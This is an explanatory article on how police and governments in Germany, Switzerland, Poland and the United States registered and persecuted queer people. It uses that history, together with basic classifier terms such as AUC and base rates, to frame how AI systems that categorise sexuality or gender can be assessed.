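# The surveillance and harassment of queer people, and its use in judging AI classification

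## The laws, the people affected and the terms used

Surveillance of queer people means identifying, watching and keeping records on them because of their sexuality or gender. Police have done this to enforce the criminal law. Employers, doctors, neighbours and relatives have also done it, sometimes on behalf of the police. The consequences have included prison, dismissal and outing, which means revealing a person's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. Some researchers now cite this history when they assess software that recognises faces, predicts sexual orientation or assigns people a gender.

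Queer and LGBTQ are interchangeable umbrella terms for people whose sexual orientation or gender identity differs from the social norm. Older records use older words, including two that came from reformers. A German-speaking campaigner against the sodomy laws coined "Homosexualität" in 1869, and the physician Magnus Hirschfeld coined "transvestite" in 1910 for a group that included drag performers, people who cross-dressed for pleasure and people who might now call themselves trans. Arolsen Archives' *The long road to legal reform* recounts that by the late 1930s concentration camp clerks were writing "Homo" on prisoners' registration cards.

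### Acts and identities

Most laws against homosexuality ban particular acts. Trinidad and Tobago's Sexual Offences Act 1986, which a court struck down in part in November 2026, banned "buggery". It also banned other "sex acts", with an exemption for a consenting man and woman over 16 in private, according to the case summary in the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council's *The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago and others v Jason Jones* (2026). A prosecutor had to prove what two people did, regardless of how they saw themselves. A state can also target people for being gay or trans, or for seeming to be, using different evidence such as a membership, a photograph or a neighbour's opinion.

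Germany's Paragraph 175 shows how easily a state can move from punishing acts to targeting people for their identity. The statute entered the new German Empire's criminal code in 1871 and remained in German law, in changing versions, until 1994. It punished "unnatural sexual acts" between males with imprisonment. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Paragraph 175 and the Nazi Campaign against Homosexuality*, no German statute ever made it a crime to identify as gay. Before the Nazis came to power, courts took "unnatural" to mean an "intercourse-like" act. Police often had to catch the men during such an act to prove it, and there were typically a few hundred convictions a year.

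In 1935 Nazi jurists deleted the word "unnatural" from Paragraph 175. The law now punished any man who committed "sexual acts" with another man, and courts could convict for a touch or a look. Convictions rose from 948 in 1934 to 5,320 in 1936 and about 8,500 in 1938. A new section, 175a, set penalties of up to ten years' hard labour in four situations, including prostitution and sex with a man under 21.

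On paper, this law still punished conduct. *The Nazi Persecution of Queer & Trans People*, by the Pink Triangle Legacies Project, explains that most Nazi leaders did not think people were born homosexual. They saw homosexuality as a behaviour that could spread and that punishment might cure. But once a look counted as an act, it became harder to separate punishing conduct from punishing a kind of person. Men look at each other in bars all the time, and a policeman has a reason to record it only if he already believes one of them is homosexual. In the concentration camps the distinction disappeared, because the pink triangle marked a man convicted of an act as a kind of person. Scholars estimate that the Nazis sent between 5,000 and 15,000 men to the camps as "homosexual" offenders.

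West Germany kept the Nazis' 1935 wording after the war. East Germany went back to the narrower 1871 text within a year of its founding and stopped enforcing it in 1957. Between 1949 and 1969, West German police arrested about 100,000 men, and the courts convicted about 59,000 of them. That is slightly more than the roughly 53,400 convictions of the Nazi years, though over a longer period and with much shorter sentences. Germany overturned the Nazi-era convictions in 2002 and the postwar ones in 2017.

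Some recent laws and bills name identities, outright or in part. Niger's penal code of June 2026 sets five to ten years in prison for anyone who "practices lesbian, gay, bisexual, trans-gender, Queer, intersex, Asexual (LGBTQIA+) acts", as quoted in Associated Press' *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (2026), though it is unclear what an intersex or asexual act would be. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Ghana* (2026), a bill that Ghana's parliament passed in 2026 would criminalise "real or imputed" LGBTI people. "Imputed" means that someone else's belief that a person is LGBTI is enough. De Barros (2026) reported in *Ghana's Anti-LGBTQ+ Bill* that the bill had not yet reached the president in early November because parliament still had to correct errors in it.

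A state that has no sodomy law can still prosecute queer people under other laws. Same-sex acts are legal in Türkiye, but in September 2026 prosecutors took legal action against 162 people, nine associations and 13 businesses under laws on obscenity, prostitution and associations. In Russia, a court in Orenburg sentenced three nightclub staff to up to seven years for "extremism", on evidence that included filmed drag performances and posts on the messaging service Telegram. Both cases come from Outright International's *The Reach of the Law* (2026). Whether a country has a sodomy law is therefore only a rough guide to the danger of being identified as queer there.

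### Where same-sex acts are still a crime

In 1791, France became the first country to decriminalise same-sex sexual acts. Its example inspired a first wave of repeals in Western Europe, Latin America and the Ottoman Empire, and a second wave began in Western Europe and North America in the 1960s. Jean-François Mignot, whose dataset underlies Our World in Data's *Same-sex sexual acts legal* (2026), estimates that fewer than a quarter of the world's people lived in a country without a law against these acts in the nineteenth century, compared with more than three quarters in 2020.

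| Country | Decriminalised | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1791 | First country to do so |
| United Kingdom | 1967–1982 | At different dates in different regions |
| United States | 1962–2003 | State by state, until the Supreme Court's ruling in *Lawrence v. Texas* |
| East Germany | 1968 | Eleven years after enforcement stopped |
| West Germany | 1969 | For men over 21; full repeal in 1994 |
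| Singapore | 2022 | |
| Namibia | 2024 | |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2026 | Court ruling of 10 November |

These dates are not always final. Trinidad and Tobago's High Court struck down the country's ban in 2018, the Court of Appeal restored a ban in 2025, and the Privy Council in London, the country's highest court, struck that down in 2026, according to Outright International's *Highest Appeal Court Strikes Down Trinidad and Tobago's Same-Sex Criminalization Laws* (2026). Nobody can appeal the Privy Council's ruling, the Jamaica Gleaner noted in *Privy Council rules gay sex not a crime in Trinidad and Tobago* (2026). Police also sometimes keep making arrests after a ruling. In one Louisiana parish, officers arrested 12 men for "crimes against nature" between 2011 and 2014, about a decade after *Lawrence*, according to Ringrose and Wood in *A Look Back at the Role of Law*.

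Stewart (2026), in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*, counted 65 countries with such laws on 18 November 2026, after adding Niger and removing Trinidad and Tobago. *Pride Month* (2026), by ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI groups, also gave a total of 65, for member states of the United Nations. ILGA World drew its map in May, before either change, but adding one country and removing the other would not alter its total. The two lists may still include different countries. Stewart, for instance, counts Indonesia, where only some local jurisdictions have such a law.

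The number of countries that criminalise same-sex relations fell from more than 90 at the start of the 2000s to a low of 63, but it is now rising, at least for the moment. Burkina Faso and Mali passed laws in 2025, and Niger followed in 2026. Someone in Niger who wrote openly about a same-sex relationship in May 2026 was describing something legal, but from 11 June a prosecutor could take an interest in the same words.

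In 48 of the 65 countries in Outright International's *Global Map* (2026), these laws have colonial origins or influences. The Human Dignity Trust, a legal charity, traces the laws of more than half of the criminalising countries to Britain. Penalties vary widely, and courts in Somalia, Uganda and Mauritania can impose the death penalty.

### Who is in the police files

Paragraph 175 applied only to men, so the files German police left are mostly about men. Nazi lawyers debated at length in 1935 whether to add women but decided against it, partly because women held no positions of power and partly because, in the lawyers' view, a lesbian could still be made to bear children. They also thought women were so openly affectionate with one another that police would waste time trying to tell innocent gestures from indecent ones.

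Women were persecuted too, but the evidence is in different records. Police and prosecutors used the laws on public disturbance, sex with dependants and child abuse against them. The camps held some lesbians as "anti-social elements" or "political prisoners", so a search for pink triangles will miss them. In Austria, by then part of Nazi Germany, sex between women was itself a crime. After the war, and into at least the 1980s, West German courts took children away from mothers known to be lesbians, so some mothers kept their partners secret. A custody file may be the only official record that a woman was a lesbian, and mothers who succeeded in hiding their relationships left no such record.

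Records list trans people under categories that misdescribe them. Police often arrested trans women under Paragraph 175 as homosexual men, among them Liddy Bacroff, whose case the historian Bodie Ashton has studied. In 1933 police arrested Fritz Kitzing, a gender-nonconforming person wearing women's clothes, under the law against homelessness and begging. A count of "homosexual men" therefore includes people who were not men, and a search for trans people has to include arrests for homelessness and begging. The relevant offences still vary today. Human Rights Watch lists laws against "posing as" another sex in Malaysia, against men who "dress as women" in South Sudan and against men who wear their hair long in Malawi.

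Even for gay men, the files are a poor guide to how many there were. Convictions rose almost ninefold between 1934 and 1938 because the law had changed and police put more effort into enforcing it. The way police found suspects skewed the files further. Raids produced little, but denunciations, meaning reports to the authorities by neighbours, colleagues or relatives, led to perhaps tens of thousands of arrests and convictions, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Gay Men under the Nazi Regime*. Denouncers wrote of men who were "effeminate" or "unmanly", and recent research suggests that people who broke gender norms ran a higher risk of denunciation whether or not they were queer. Interrogators then forced those arrested to name their sexual partners, so one arrest led police to a whole circle of friends. A discreet man whose friends stayed out of trouble might never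 appear in the files, and wealthier men found it easier to hide.

The totals also need to be read carefully. The usual figure of about 100,000 arrests under the Nazis counts some men more than once. Nearly half of the arrests did not lead to a conviction, and some of the men convicted did not think of themselves as gay.

Much of what queer people wrote about themselves is gone. In 1933 Nazi students ransacked Hirschfeld's Institute for Sexual Science and destroyed nearly 20,000 books, articles and artefacts. After 1945 many survivors were afraid to testify because the law used to convict them was still in force. Historians have therefore had to work largely from police, court and camp records, which are good evidence of what officials did but much weaker evidence of who queer people were or how many there were.

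### Classifiers and their mistakes

A classifier is a program that assigns people or things to categories from measured features. A spam filter, for example, uses the words in a message to classify it as spam or not spam. Most classifiers learn from training data, which are examples that somebody has already labelled. What a classifier learns depends on those labels. If a programmer trained one on the German police files, with "arrested under Paragraph 175" as the label for homosexuality, it would learn to pick out people who resembled the ones police arrested. A lesbian whom the camps filed as "anti-social" would enter the training data as an example of someone who was not homosexual.

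A false positive is a person whom the classifier wrongly places in a group. The Nazi lawyers who worried about misreading women's affection were worrying about false positives. A false negative is a member of the group whom the classifier misses. Most classifiers give each person a score, and somebody picks the threshold above which a person is flagged. A lower threshold flags more members of the group but also more people outside it.

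Researchers often sum up a classifier's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the classifier scores a random member of the group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two members score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2, there are four possible pairs of a member and a non-member. The member scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

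The AUC leaves out the base rate, which is the share of a population that belongs to the group. This matters a lot when the group is small. In a town of 10,000 people where 5% are members, a classifier that catches 80% of members and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else would flag 400 of the 500 members and 1,900 of the 9,500 others. About 17% of the 2,300 people flagged would be members. In a test where half the people are members, the same classifier with the same threshold would have the same AUC, but about 80% of the people it flagged would be members. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of members caught and *f* the share of non-members wrongly flagged, the share of flagged people who are members is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

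Two further terms concern software that measures the body. Biometric identification establishes who somebody is, as when a shop's camera system compares each customer's face with photographs of known shoplifters and returns a name. Biometric categorisation puts people into groups, as when the system estimates how many men and how many women came in that day, and it does not need anybody's name. For queer people, the risk of identification is that it can place a named person at a gay bar, while the risk of categorisation is that it can attach a label such as "male" or "homosexual" to a stranger, rightly or wrongly. An operator who combines the two could build a register, which is an organised, searchable set of records that names people.

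Historians know what happened to the men whose names German police recorded. Nobody yet knows how a classifier that a laboratory finished last month will affect people, though its AUC may have been measured. What can we learn from past persecution about a system that has not yet harmed anyone?

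## How police compiled and used registers of homosexual men

Police have kept registers of homosexual men both where sex between men was a crime and where it was legal. France decriminalised it in 1791, but in the nineteenth century the Paris police still kept registers of "pédérastes", as they called such men. In Germany, where it was a crime, police in several parts of the country had been keeping lists for many years by the time the Nazis came to power in 1933.

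### Berlin's card index

Berlin police were keeping lists of homosexual men before 1900, the approximate date some accounts give for the first German lists. Other accounts date them to the 1860s. *Nicht nur Verfolgung* (Dobler 1999), a history of dealings between the police and the early gay movement, describes a card index that belonged to Leopold von Meerscheidt-Hüllessem, who ran the criminal police department that dealt with both homosexuality and blackmail. He died in December 1900, so the index must be older than that. When Prince Max of Baden became chancellor in 1918, insiders recalled that Berlin detectives had put him on their "list" when he was a young guards lieutenant. Max was born in 1867, so if they remembered correctly, the list existed by about 1890. A start in the 1860s is possible, since Prussia punished sex between men before Paragraph 175 existed, but none of this evidence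 goes back that far.

The department handled both homosexuality and blackmail because blackmailers so often threatened to expose homosexual men. According to Dobler, its officers mostly left the men alone and stepped in when somebody complained. From 1897 Meerscheidt-Hüllessem advised Magnus Hirschfeld's campaign group on blackmail cases. His successor, Hans von Tresckow, wrote against Paragraph 175 after he retired, and Tresckow's deputy, Heinrich Kopp, signed the petition to abolish it. Tresckow knew about the industrialist Friedrich Alfred Krupp because Krupp was in the card index. A Social Democratic newspaper, not the police, outed Krupp in 1902, and Dobler writes that Krupp then killed himself.

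This account may be slightly too kind to the police. Dobler wanted to correct histories that treat gay men of the period only as victims, and he relies heavily on the officers' writings and on Hirschfeld, who needed police goodwill. Berlin police also carried out huge street raids in the early 1920s. Still, the lists did not lead to mass arrests as long as the police had little interest in making them. Convictions under Paragraph 175 fell from 1,226 in 1926 to 618 in 1931, while police in various places went on keeping lists.

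That changed in 1933, when the new government dismissed Kopp and promoted Bernhard Strewe, who by then headed the Berlin department. Strewe had argued for a harsher Paragraph 175 in 1929, and he joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. Function creep is the use of data or a system for a purpose other than its original one. Records from a department that pursued blackmailers were especially open to it, because a blackmail file also names the victim.

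### The lists go to Berlin

In autumn 1934 the Berlin Gestapo, the political police, told local police forces to send in lists of all men they believed had engaged in same-sex behaviour. Local lists already existed, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, but no single office had held them all before. The Gestapo also asked which of the men belonged to Nazi organisations and which had earlier convictions under Paragraph 175. The lists later became known as "pink lists", a name that neither the Nazis nor the police used.

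The question about Nazi organisations fits the events of that summer, when Hitler ordered the murder of Ernst Röhm, the leader of the party's paramilitary SA, in a power struggle. Nazi propaganda used Röhm's homosexuality to help justify the killing, and the police first looked for homosexual cliques in the party and the civil service. Then, in late 1934, the Gestapo raided bars in Berlin and Munich and arrested many men who had nothing to do with politics. Some of these men admitted to acts that the law did not then punish, expecting to be released, but the police sent them to concentration camps.

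In June 1935 the government widened Paragraph 175 to cover conduct that had been legal, and the courts applied the new wording to earlier acts too. Police could therefore list a man in 1934 for something that was not yet a crime, and a court could later convict him of it. Anyone who judged the risk of a register by the law in force when police compiled it would have missed this.

In 1936 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and of the German police, set up the Reich Central Office for the Combating of Homosexuality and Abortion. Himmler thought both threatened the birth rate. The office belonged to the criminal police but worked closely with the Gestapo. It held conferences and issued directives to local forces. The Gestapo could send a special unit to train local detectives in districts that brought too few charges. In March 1937 Himmler ordered police departments to list suspected homosexuals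 and make them register changes of address. That July, according to Archivportal-D, the government finished bringing the criminal police of all the German states under one national office.

Local practice still varied. In *Die Kölner Kriminalpolizei zwischen Verbrechensaufklärung und „vorbeugender Verbrechensbekämpfung“*, a study of the Cologne criminal police, Müller (1999) found that the Gestapo led the investigations in Düsseldorf. In nearby Cologne, the Gestapo seems to have left them to the criminal police. A man's risk depended partly on which force had his name and how actively it investigated.

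### Where the names came from

Many of the names came from records that queer people had kept themselves. Associations had membership lists, and magazines had their subscribers' addresses. In 1933 many organisations tried to destroy such papers before the Nazis could get them. The Magnus Hirschfeld Federal Foundation's *endangered living* (2025), an exhibition on queer life under the Nazis, says that members, subscribers and customers on mailing lists were all at risk. When police searched a home, they also looked for names in address books, letters and diaries, and investigated those people. An address book doesn't show which contacts are lovers, so police could also suspect people the owner knew for other reasons, such as his dentist.

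Police also asked the public to look out for suspects. Their instructions described flamboyant men, men who avoided women, men who walked arm in arm and men who took a double room at a hotel. They asked hairdressers, bathhouse attendants, hotel receptionists and railway porters to report anything suspicious. Some departments called in whole classes of teenage boys and questioned them about their sexual experiences. By 1939 almost a quarter of all charges concerned such youthful experiences.

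The other main source was interrogation. In September 1938 police in Cologne arrested a worker, Heinrich B., for behaving "suspiciously" in a bar called the Erpeler Ley. He looked through a card index of photographs and picked out Gottfried G. as a man he had had sex with. G. said he could not remember it, but when the police brought the two men face to face, he recognised B. and confessed. G. was already in the index, so the police now had a new case against a man they already knew.

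Müller thinks that nearly every homosexual man arrested in Cologne had to look through this index, which held more than 100 entries in 1938. Müller could trace little else that it recorded besides photographs and whether a man worked as a prostitute. Whenever detectives used the index, they exposed the men in it, because strangers, including male prostitutes, saw their faces and learned why they were listed.

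Men under interrogation would protect one another by admitting to sex with, say, two strangers whose names they did not know. If the police later found a partner, the man could say that this partner was one of the two strangers, and so avoid a new charge. The police knew this trick, which is partly why they pressed for exact details and relied on photographs and confrontations.

The police also had a statistical reason to keep pressing, because every sexual act with a different partner that a man confessed to counted as a solved crime. A detective who got a man to confess to ten partners was credited with ten solved crimes, even if some of the partners didn't exist. Police can usually check a burglary confession against a reported break-in, but nobody had reported most of these acts, so there was nothing to check the confessions against.

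Some detectives used torture to get confessions. Müller describes kicks, beatings and a caged-off space of 58 by 160 centimetres in a Düsseldorf police cell, where police held men for up to 18 days. Prosecutors opened a case against two Gestapo officers in October 1938 because they had extorted so many confessions. Some of the names in the files must therefore be false, but the police had little reason to find out which, and it is no longer possible to tell how many.

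### What a file held and what came of it

Personal files held much more than the photographs police used in Cologne to recognise people. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Criminal Police records on homosexuals* (2018) is an inventory of 948 Berlin police files. Its entries mention identification photographs, arrest warrants, custody orders, instructions for regular police monitoring and, in one case, a proposal to send the man to a concentration camp. Most of the files concern gay men and lesbians, but others deal with robbery or with "race defilement", the Nazi crime of sex between Jews and non-Jews. One file covers 24 years, from 1932, when its subject was 17 or 18, to 1956, though the inventory does not give the reason for it.

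Monitoring, which had no fixed end, was the milder of two measures that police could impose without a new conviction. A government decree of December 1937 gave police about 20 restrictions to choose from. A man under monitoring could not leave his town, even for a few hours. He had to stay at home at night and hand over a house key so that officers could check on him without warning. He also had to report to the police regularly; one pharmacist's booklet has a stamp for every tenth day from August 1942 to August 1944.

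Edmund W., a former prostitute in Cologne, was one of the men under these rules. The police banned him from three streets and from the Erpeler Ley, the bar where they had arrested Heinrich B. An officer who checked his flat at 11.15 one night in October 1939 found nothing unusual. In January 1940 police found him in the waiting room of the main station at night. Because of what they already had on file about him, they decided that he was looking for clients and ordered him to a concentration camp the same day.

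The harsher measure was "preventive detention", which meant a concentration camp. Detectives noted when a man was due to leave prison and told the prison in advance to hand him over to them instead. In July 1940 Himmler's office ordered preventive detention for every man who had "seduced" more than one partner. To apply that rule, the police needed a count of a man's partners, which their interrogations had produced. Police also told prisoners that they could probably avoid or leave a camp if they "volunteered" for castration.

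Most men on the lists were not sent to a camp. The Museum reports that most of the convicted men were released after serving their sentences. Published figures vary, partly because sources count different things.

| Outcome, 1933–1945 | Estimate | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | About 100,000 | Counts some men more than once |
| Convictions in ordinary courts | About 50,000 | |
| Convictions in military courts | 6,400 to 7,000 | |
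| Convictions in SS courts | Unknown | No exact figures survive |
| Men in concentration camps as "homosexual" prisoners | 5,000 to 15,000 | One narrower estimate is 5,000 to 6,000 |

Grau's review of the research, *Die Verfolgung der Homosexualität im Nationalsozialismus*, is the source of the figure for ordinary courts and also puts military convictions at almost 6,500. An estimated 60% of the men in the camps died there.

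The arrest figures for the peak years conflict. One account puts arrests at nearly 78,000 between 1936 and 1939, and another at nearly 95,000 between 1937 and 1939. If there were only about 100,000 arrests in the whole Nazi period, the second figure leaves about 5,000 for all the other years, but the courts convicted 5,320 men in 1936 alone. Either the total is too low or the second figure is too high, so it is safer to rely on the convictions.

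Even by the highest estimates, the police reached only a minority, and they had nothing close to a complete register. The Magnus Hirschfeld Federal Foundation says that most queer people lived through the Nazi years undisturbed, though they may still have lived in fear.

### How much the lists mattered

For Cologne at least, Müller disagrees with the Museum's view that denunciations were very effective. He thinks most arrests there and in other big cities came from the police's own work, such as patrols, surveillance and special operations, and that reports from the public played only a minor part. He cites the historian Burkhard Jellonnek, who found that the Gestapo mostly waited for reports in the countryside but went looking for suspects in the cities.

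Both accounts can be right for different places. Gay men in cities met in parks, stations and public toilets, where a policeman who knew the scene could find them. Villages had few such places, but neighbours there noticed things. Müller acknowledges that his view of Cologne rests on uneven evidence. The largest group of surviving police files there comes from a special operation in the summer of 1938, which makes the police look active.

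By one estimate, 35% of arrests in Germany came from denunciations and 10% from raids. Another 30% came from the "snowball method", in which police arrested one man, questioned him, searched his belongings and then pursued the people he knew. The other 25% are unexplained, and there is no separate figure for arrests that began with a name on a list.

The cases suggest that the lists were mainly useful to police once they had a first suspect, though this reading would be wrong if most of the unexplained quarter came straight from the lists.

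Police found the first suspect through a neighbour's letter or a raid. They then used photographs, address books and old files to identify his friends, and monitoring orders to keep track of him after his release. The lists helped police find more men from each arrest, but someone outside the police often had to start the process.

### After 1945

West German police still had a reason to keep lists after the Nazi state ended, because they had to enforce the 1935 version of Paragraph 175. In 1950 and 1951, authorities in Frankfurt opened proceedings against more than 200 people, which began a wave of prosecutions across the country. In 1957, two gay men asked the Constitutional Court to overturn their convictions. The court refused and held that the Nazis had enacted the 1935 version properly. Grau notes that the public continued to believe the men convicted under it had been rightly convicted.

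It is harder to say how many West German police forces kept using lists from before 1945. According to Grau, even the Nazi-era methods of the Gestapo, the criminal police and the prosecutors still lack proper study. Most German archives do not list "homosexuality" in their catalogues, so historians looking for a card index have to guess which boxes might contain it.

Police in several Swiss cantons kept "homo registers" for decades, although Switzerland had decriminalised sex between men in 1942. Abolishing the registers was one of the main demands of the country's first Christopher Street Day marches in the late 1970s. Zurich gave up its register in 1979, and Basel and Bern followed under public pressure, but the Bern police secretly continued the practice until about 1990, when new protests and negotiations ended it.

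### Operation Hyacinth

Poland did not imprison people for homosexuality, but people merely suspected of it could lose their jobs or be blackmailed, according to n-ost's *When We Stopped Hating Ourselves*. On 15 November 1985 the interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, launched Operation Hyacinth, a nationwide effort to register homosexuals and their contacts. Officers picked people up at colleges, factories and offices, took their fingerprints, and opened a file on each person titled "Card of a homosexual". They had registered about 11,000 people by the time the operation ended in 1987, and they kept adding files into 1988.

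The government said it wanted to control HIV and to fight prostitution and criminal gangs. The security service also wanted material to blackmail people into cooperating, and it checked for signs of political opposition. Officers pressed some detainees to describe their sex lives or to name colleagues. They made some sign a statement that they had been homosexual since birth and had no interest in minors. The statement was of little use in court because it confessed to nothing illegal, but an officer could threaten to show it to the person's family or employer.

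In December 1988 a government spokesman denied that the operation had taken place. That same month Kiszczak admitted in a private meeting with Professor Mikołaj Kozakiewicz that the files existed, but said they covered only people involved in crime. Kozakiewicz later said he had evidence that this was untrue. After the communist state ended, LGBT people asked the Institute of National Remembrance, which looks after the communist-era police archives, to destroy the files. The institute replied that this would be illegal. In 2008 it also refused to investigate Kiszczak, saying the operation had been "preventive" and lawful under the rules of the time.

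The institute's position on the files has some merit, because they are evidence of what the police did. Historians would know far less about Nazi Germany if somebody had burned the Cologne files. But the people named in the institute's files never agreed to have them kept as evidence, and many were still alive. Sealing the files for a lifetime would protect those people and preserve the record, provided later governments kept the files sealed.

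### A keyword in a database

In July 2005, eleven years after Germany abolished Paragraph 175, it emerged that police in Bavaria, Thuringia and North Rhine-Westphalia were using case-management software that could record whether a person in a case was homosexual. Officers could also mark a crime scene as a place that gays and lesbians frequented. DW's *Sexuality at Issue in Police Case Files* (2005) reports that typing "omosex" brought up every case file involving homosexual people or gay meeting places. The missing first letter suggests that the software searched for fragments of words, so one query would find both "Homosexueller" and "homosexuell".

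The data protection commissioner of North Rhine-Westphalia, Bettina Sokol, called the practice "very questionable" and said that police should record sexual orientation only in exceptional cases and under strict rules. Volker Beck, a member of parliament, compared it with the pink lists. VelsPol, an association of gay and lesbian police employees, suspected that the practice was widespread and pointed out that one of the programs listed gay meeting places alongside "peepshow", "brothel" and "prostitution area". Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia then blocked the category for meeting places, but the keyword "homosexual" still worked.

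Beck's comparison is fair as a warning, but the two cases differ greatly. The Gestapo asked for the names of homosexual men so it could arrest them. DW does not report that anyone used the 2005 keyword to find or harm gay people, and a detective could have had a decent reason for it, such as quickly finding similar cases when a gang is robbing gay men in a park. But Berlin's old department for homosexuality and blackmail had a comparable reason for its records, and that did not protect the people in them when the government changed.

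A paper file can usually be found only by the name or number on its cover, so finding all the homosexual men in a police archive means reading every file or keeping a second index. In 1934 the Gestapo had to ask local forces to compile lists and send them in. In a database, any field that officers fill in can serve as an index, so nobody in 2005 had to set out to make a list. Once officers had ticked the box in a few thousand unrelated cases of theft or assault, a single search could produce a register of homosexual people.

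Software also spreads a category. If a menu includes "homosexual", every officer who uses the program sees that option, including those who would never have thought of recording it. The category is harder to remove than to add, because blocking a menu item stops new entries but does not necessarily delete the old ones or the copies in backups and other systems.

Computers can also make abuse easier to detect. A database can record who searched for what and when, and it can block searches by officers who lack the right permission. A card index in a locked drawer can do neither, which helps explain how the Bern police could maintain theirs in secret. These safeguards work only if someone turns them on and someone outside the police reads the logs.

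## Security files and dismissals from government work

After the Second World War, the United States and Canada used police records on homosexuals mainly to remove people from government jobs. Doubt about an employee was enough for dismissal, without the proof of a crime that a court would require. Many people resigned as soon as someone confronted them.

Historians call the American purge the Lavender Scare. According to Adkins (2016), in *These People Are Frightened to Death*, it ran from the late 1940s through the 1960s, and between 5,000 and tens of thousands of federal workers lost their jobs. That estimate leaves out people who never applied for government work because they feared an investigation. Johnson, in *The Lavender Scare*, argues that the purge was fiercer and lasted longer than the better-known hunt for communists led by Senator Joseph McCarthy.

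### How an arrest reached an employer

The State Department quietly began removing homosexual employees in the 1940s. In February 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy accused the department of employing communists and said that two of the people he accused were homosexuals. Days later a department official, John Peurifoy, told senators that it had already forced out 91 homosexual employees. The press reported the number widely, and Senators Kenneth Wherry and Lister Hill opened an inquiry.

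The senators heard from Roy Blick, the head of Washington's vice squad, who claimed that about 3,700 homosexuals worked for the federal government. Newspapers repeated the figure, though it was close to a guess. The senators also learned that 13 of the 91 had found other federal jobs. To stop this, the Civil Service Commission, which oversaw civilian staff, proposed that police report the real nature of each arrest to the FBI. The FBI would tell the Commission, and the Commission would seek the person's removal. Agencies also had to record "the actual reasons" for resignations, which made it much harder to leave quietly and start again elsewhere.

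Many of the arrests this system relied on had never come before a judge. Vice officers arrested men in parks, public toilets and bars, usually for disorderly conduct, and Washington police let them forfeit $25 instead of appearing in court. Paying must have seemed the cheapest way to end the matter, but the arrest stayed on file, and from 1950 a man could lose his career over it.

A larger Senate inquiry followed that summer under Senator Clyde Hoey. Its staff wanted to build a central index of names, but President Truman had closed personnel files to Congress. The staff still identified people without those files. After discussing ten cases with the General Accounting Office, an investigator named James Thomas searched the committee's police records and reported two more of the office's employees. The office had not known about the charges. By then the FBI had also told police forces across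 the country to note federal employment on the fingerprint cards of people they arrested. People could now lose a government job in Washington because of an arrest in California, as the astronomer Franklin Kameny did when the Army Map Service fired him in 1957.

The inquiry's report, the U.S. Senate's *Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government* (1950), gives figures for January 1947 to October 1950. The armed services removed 4,380 people, only 470 of them after a general court martial. Civilian agencies handled 574 cases:

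| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Dismissed | 207 |
| Resigned | 213 |
| Kept on because the facts did not support the charge | 85 |
| Still under investigation | 69 |

In about one in six of the 505 closed cases, the employing agency decided that the charge was unfounded. The real share of false accusations may have been higher, because agencies had less reason to test a charge once the accused person had resigned.

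Civilian agencies handled about five cases a month involving homosexual employees before April 1950 and about 55 a month afterwards. The number rose because agencies had received Washington's arrest records and Congress was watching them. In the previous four years, 457 people arrested in Washington in cases involving homosexuality had told police that they worked for the government. The U.S. Senate report calls it "deplorable" that most of their employers had not heard about the arrests.

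The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Summary June 15, 1950* (1950) says that the Civil Service Commission sent the department 22 names, one of which did not belong to an employee. According to extracts published by the ACLU of D.C., the department retired one man with 31 years of service after an arrest and demanded another's resignation after a case that began with "information received". The memo records an investigation and "a personal hearing" in both cases.

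Investigators often began by telling a suspect that the Commission had received information that he was a homosexual, and then asked, "What comment do you care to make?" The Jewish Museum of Maryland quotes this wording in *The Lavender Scare*, a notice for a talk by Johnson. The suspect could not tell from this whether the investigator had a police record or only a neighbour's guess, so it was hard to know what to deny.

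Relatives also supplied information. Ruth Windham had already resigned from the Federal Housing Administration, apparently because of illness, when her mother told a security officer that the real reason was "homosexual activity". *An Unusual and Peculiar Relationship* (Genter 2019) recounts that Commission officials questioned Windham in 1954. A finding against her could still have kept her from getting another job.

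In April 1953 President Eisenhower signed Executive Order 10450, which listed "sexual perversion" as a factor against a person's fitness for federal employment. In effect, it banned gay men and lesbians from every federal job. Government contractors, particularly around Washington, adopted similar rules.

### The FBI's "Sex Deviates" file

The FBI had been collecting information on "sex offenders", in practice mostly gay men, since the kidnapping and murder of a boy in the winter of 1936–37. In April 1950 Blick gave the Bureau a list of government employees whom police had arrested on morals charges. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, sent 393 names to the White House, the Civil Service Commission and the armed services. These dates come from OutHistory's *FBI and Homosexuality*, a chronology that draws heavily on *Hoover's War on Gays* by the historian Douglas Charles.

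This first version of the programme relied on arrest records and fingerprints. On 20 June 1951 Hoover extended it to allegations, so a person could be added to the file without having been arrested. A memo quoted by National Review (2015) made supervisors personally responsible for underlining "in green pencil" the names of people "alleged to be sex deviates", and clerks then indexed those names.

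Names came from vice squads, from informers inside gay rights groups and, as Charles describes in an essay for OutHistory, from therapists. They also came from people arrested in unrelated cases. In 1955 agents in New Orleans arrested Louis Kerr in a case about stolen property, and he volunteered the names of 45 people he claimed to have had sex with. Under the 1951 policy, Kerr's claim was enough to index any of them who worked for the government.

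The Bureau also informed employers outside the government. In 1954 it told George Washington University about "sex deviates or Communists" on the teaching staff, and it warned a contact at New York University about an instructor. Charles told Elias (2016) that the FBI kept both facts and rumours on file, and that Hoover ran the programme on his own authority, without instructions from Truman's or Eisenhower's officials. Another historian, Claire Bond Potter, writes that several agencies had asked for the programme.

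Charles puts the file at 330,000 pages, while National Review reports 360,000 files. The FBI's own records support Charles's figure. In the *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (1977), FBI officials asked the National Archives for permission to destroy the collection and said this would free about 99 cubic feet. That space could hold 330,000 pages, but 360,000 files would fit only if they averaged about one sheet each. Nobody knows how many people the file named.

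The FBI burned the file in 1977 and 1978. Officials requesting its destruction said it was mostly copies and that the Bureau could still find the originals through its central index. Many of the allegations survived elsewhere, but people lost the easiest way to find out whether the FBI had listed them. Charles identified some of the targets because clerks had written the file's number in the margins of documents they copied into it.

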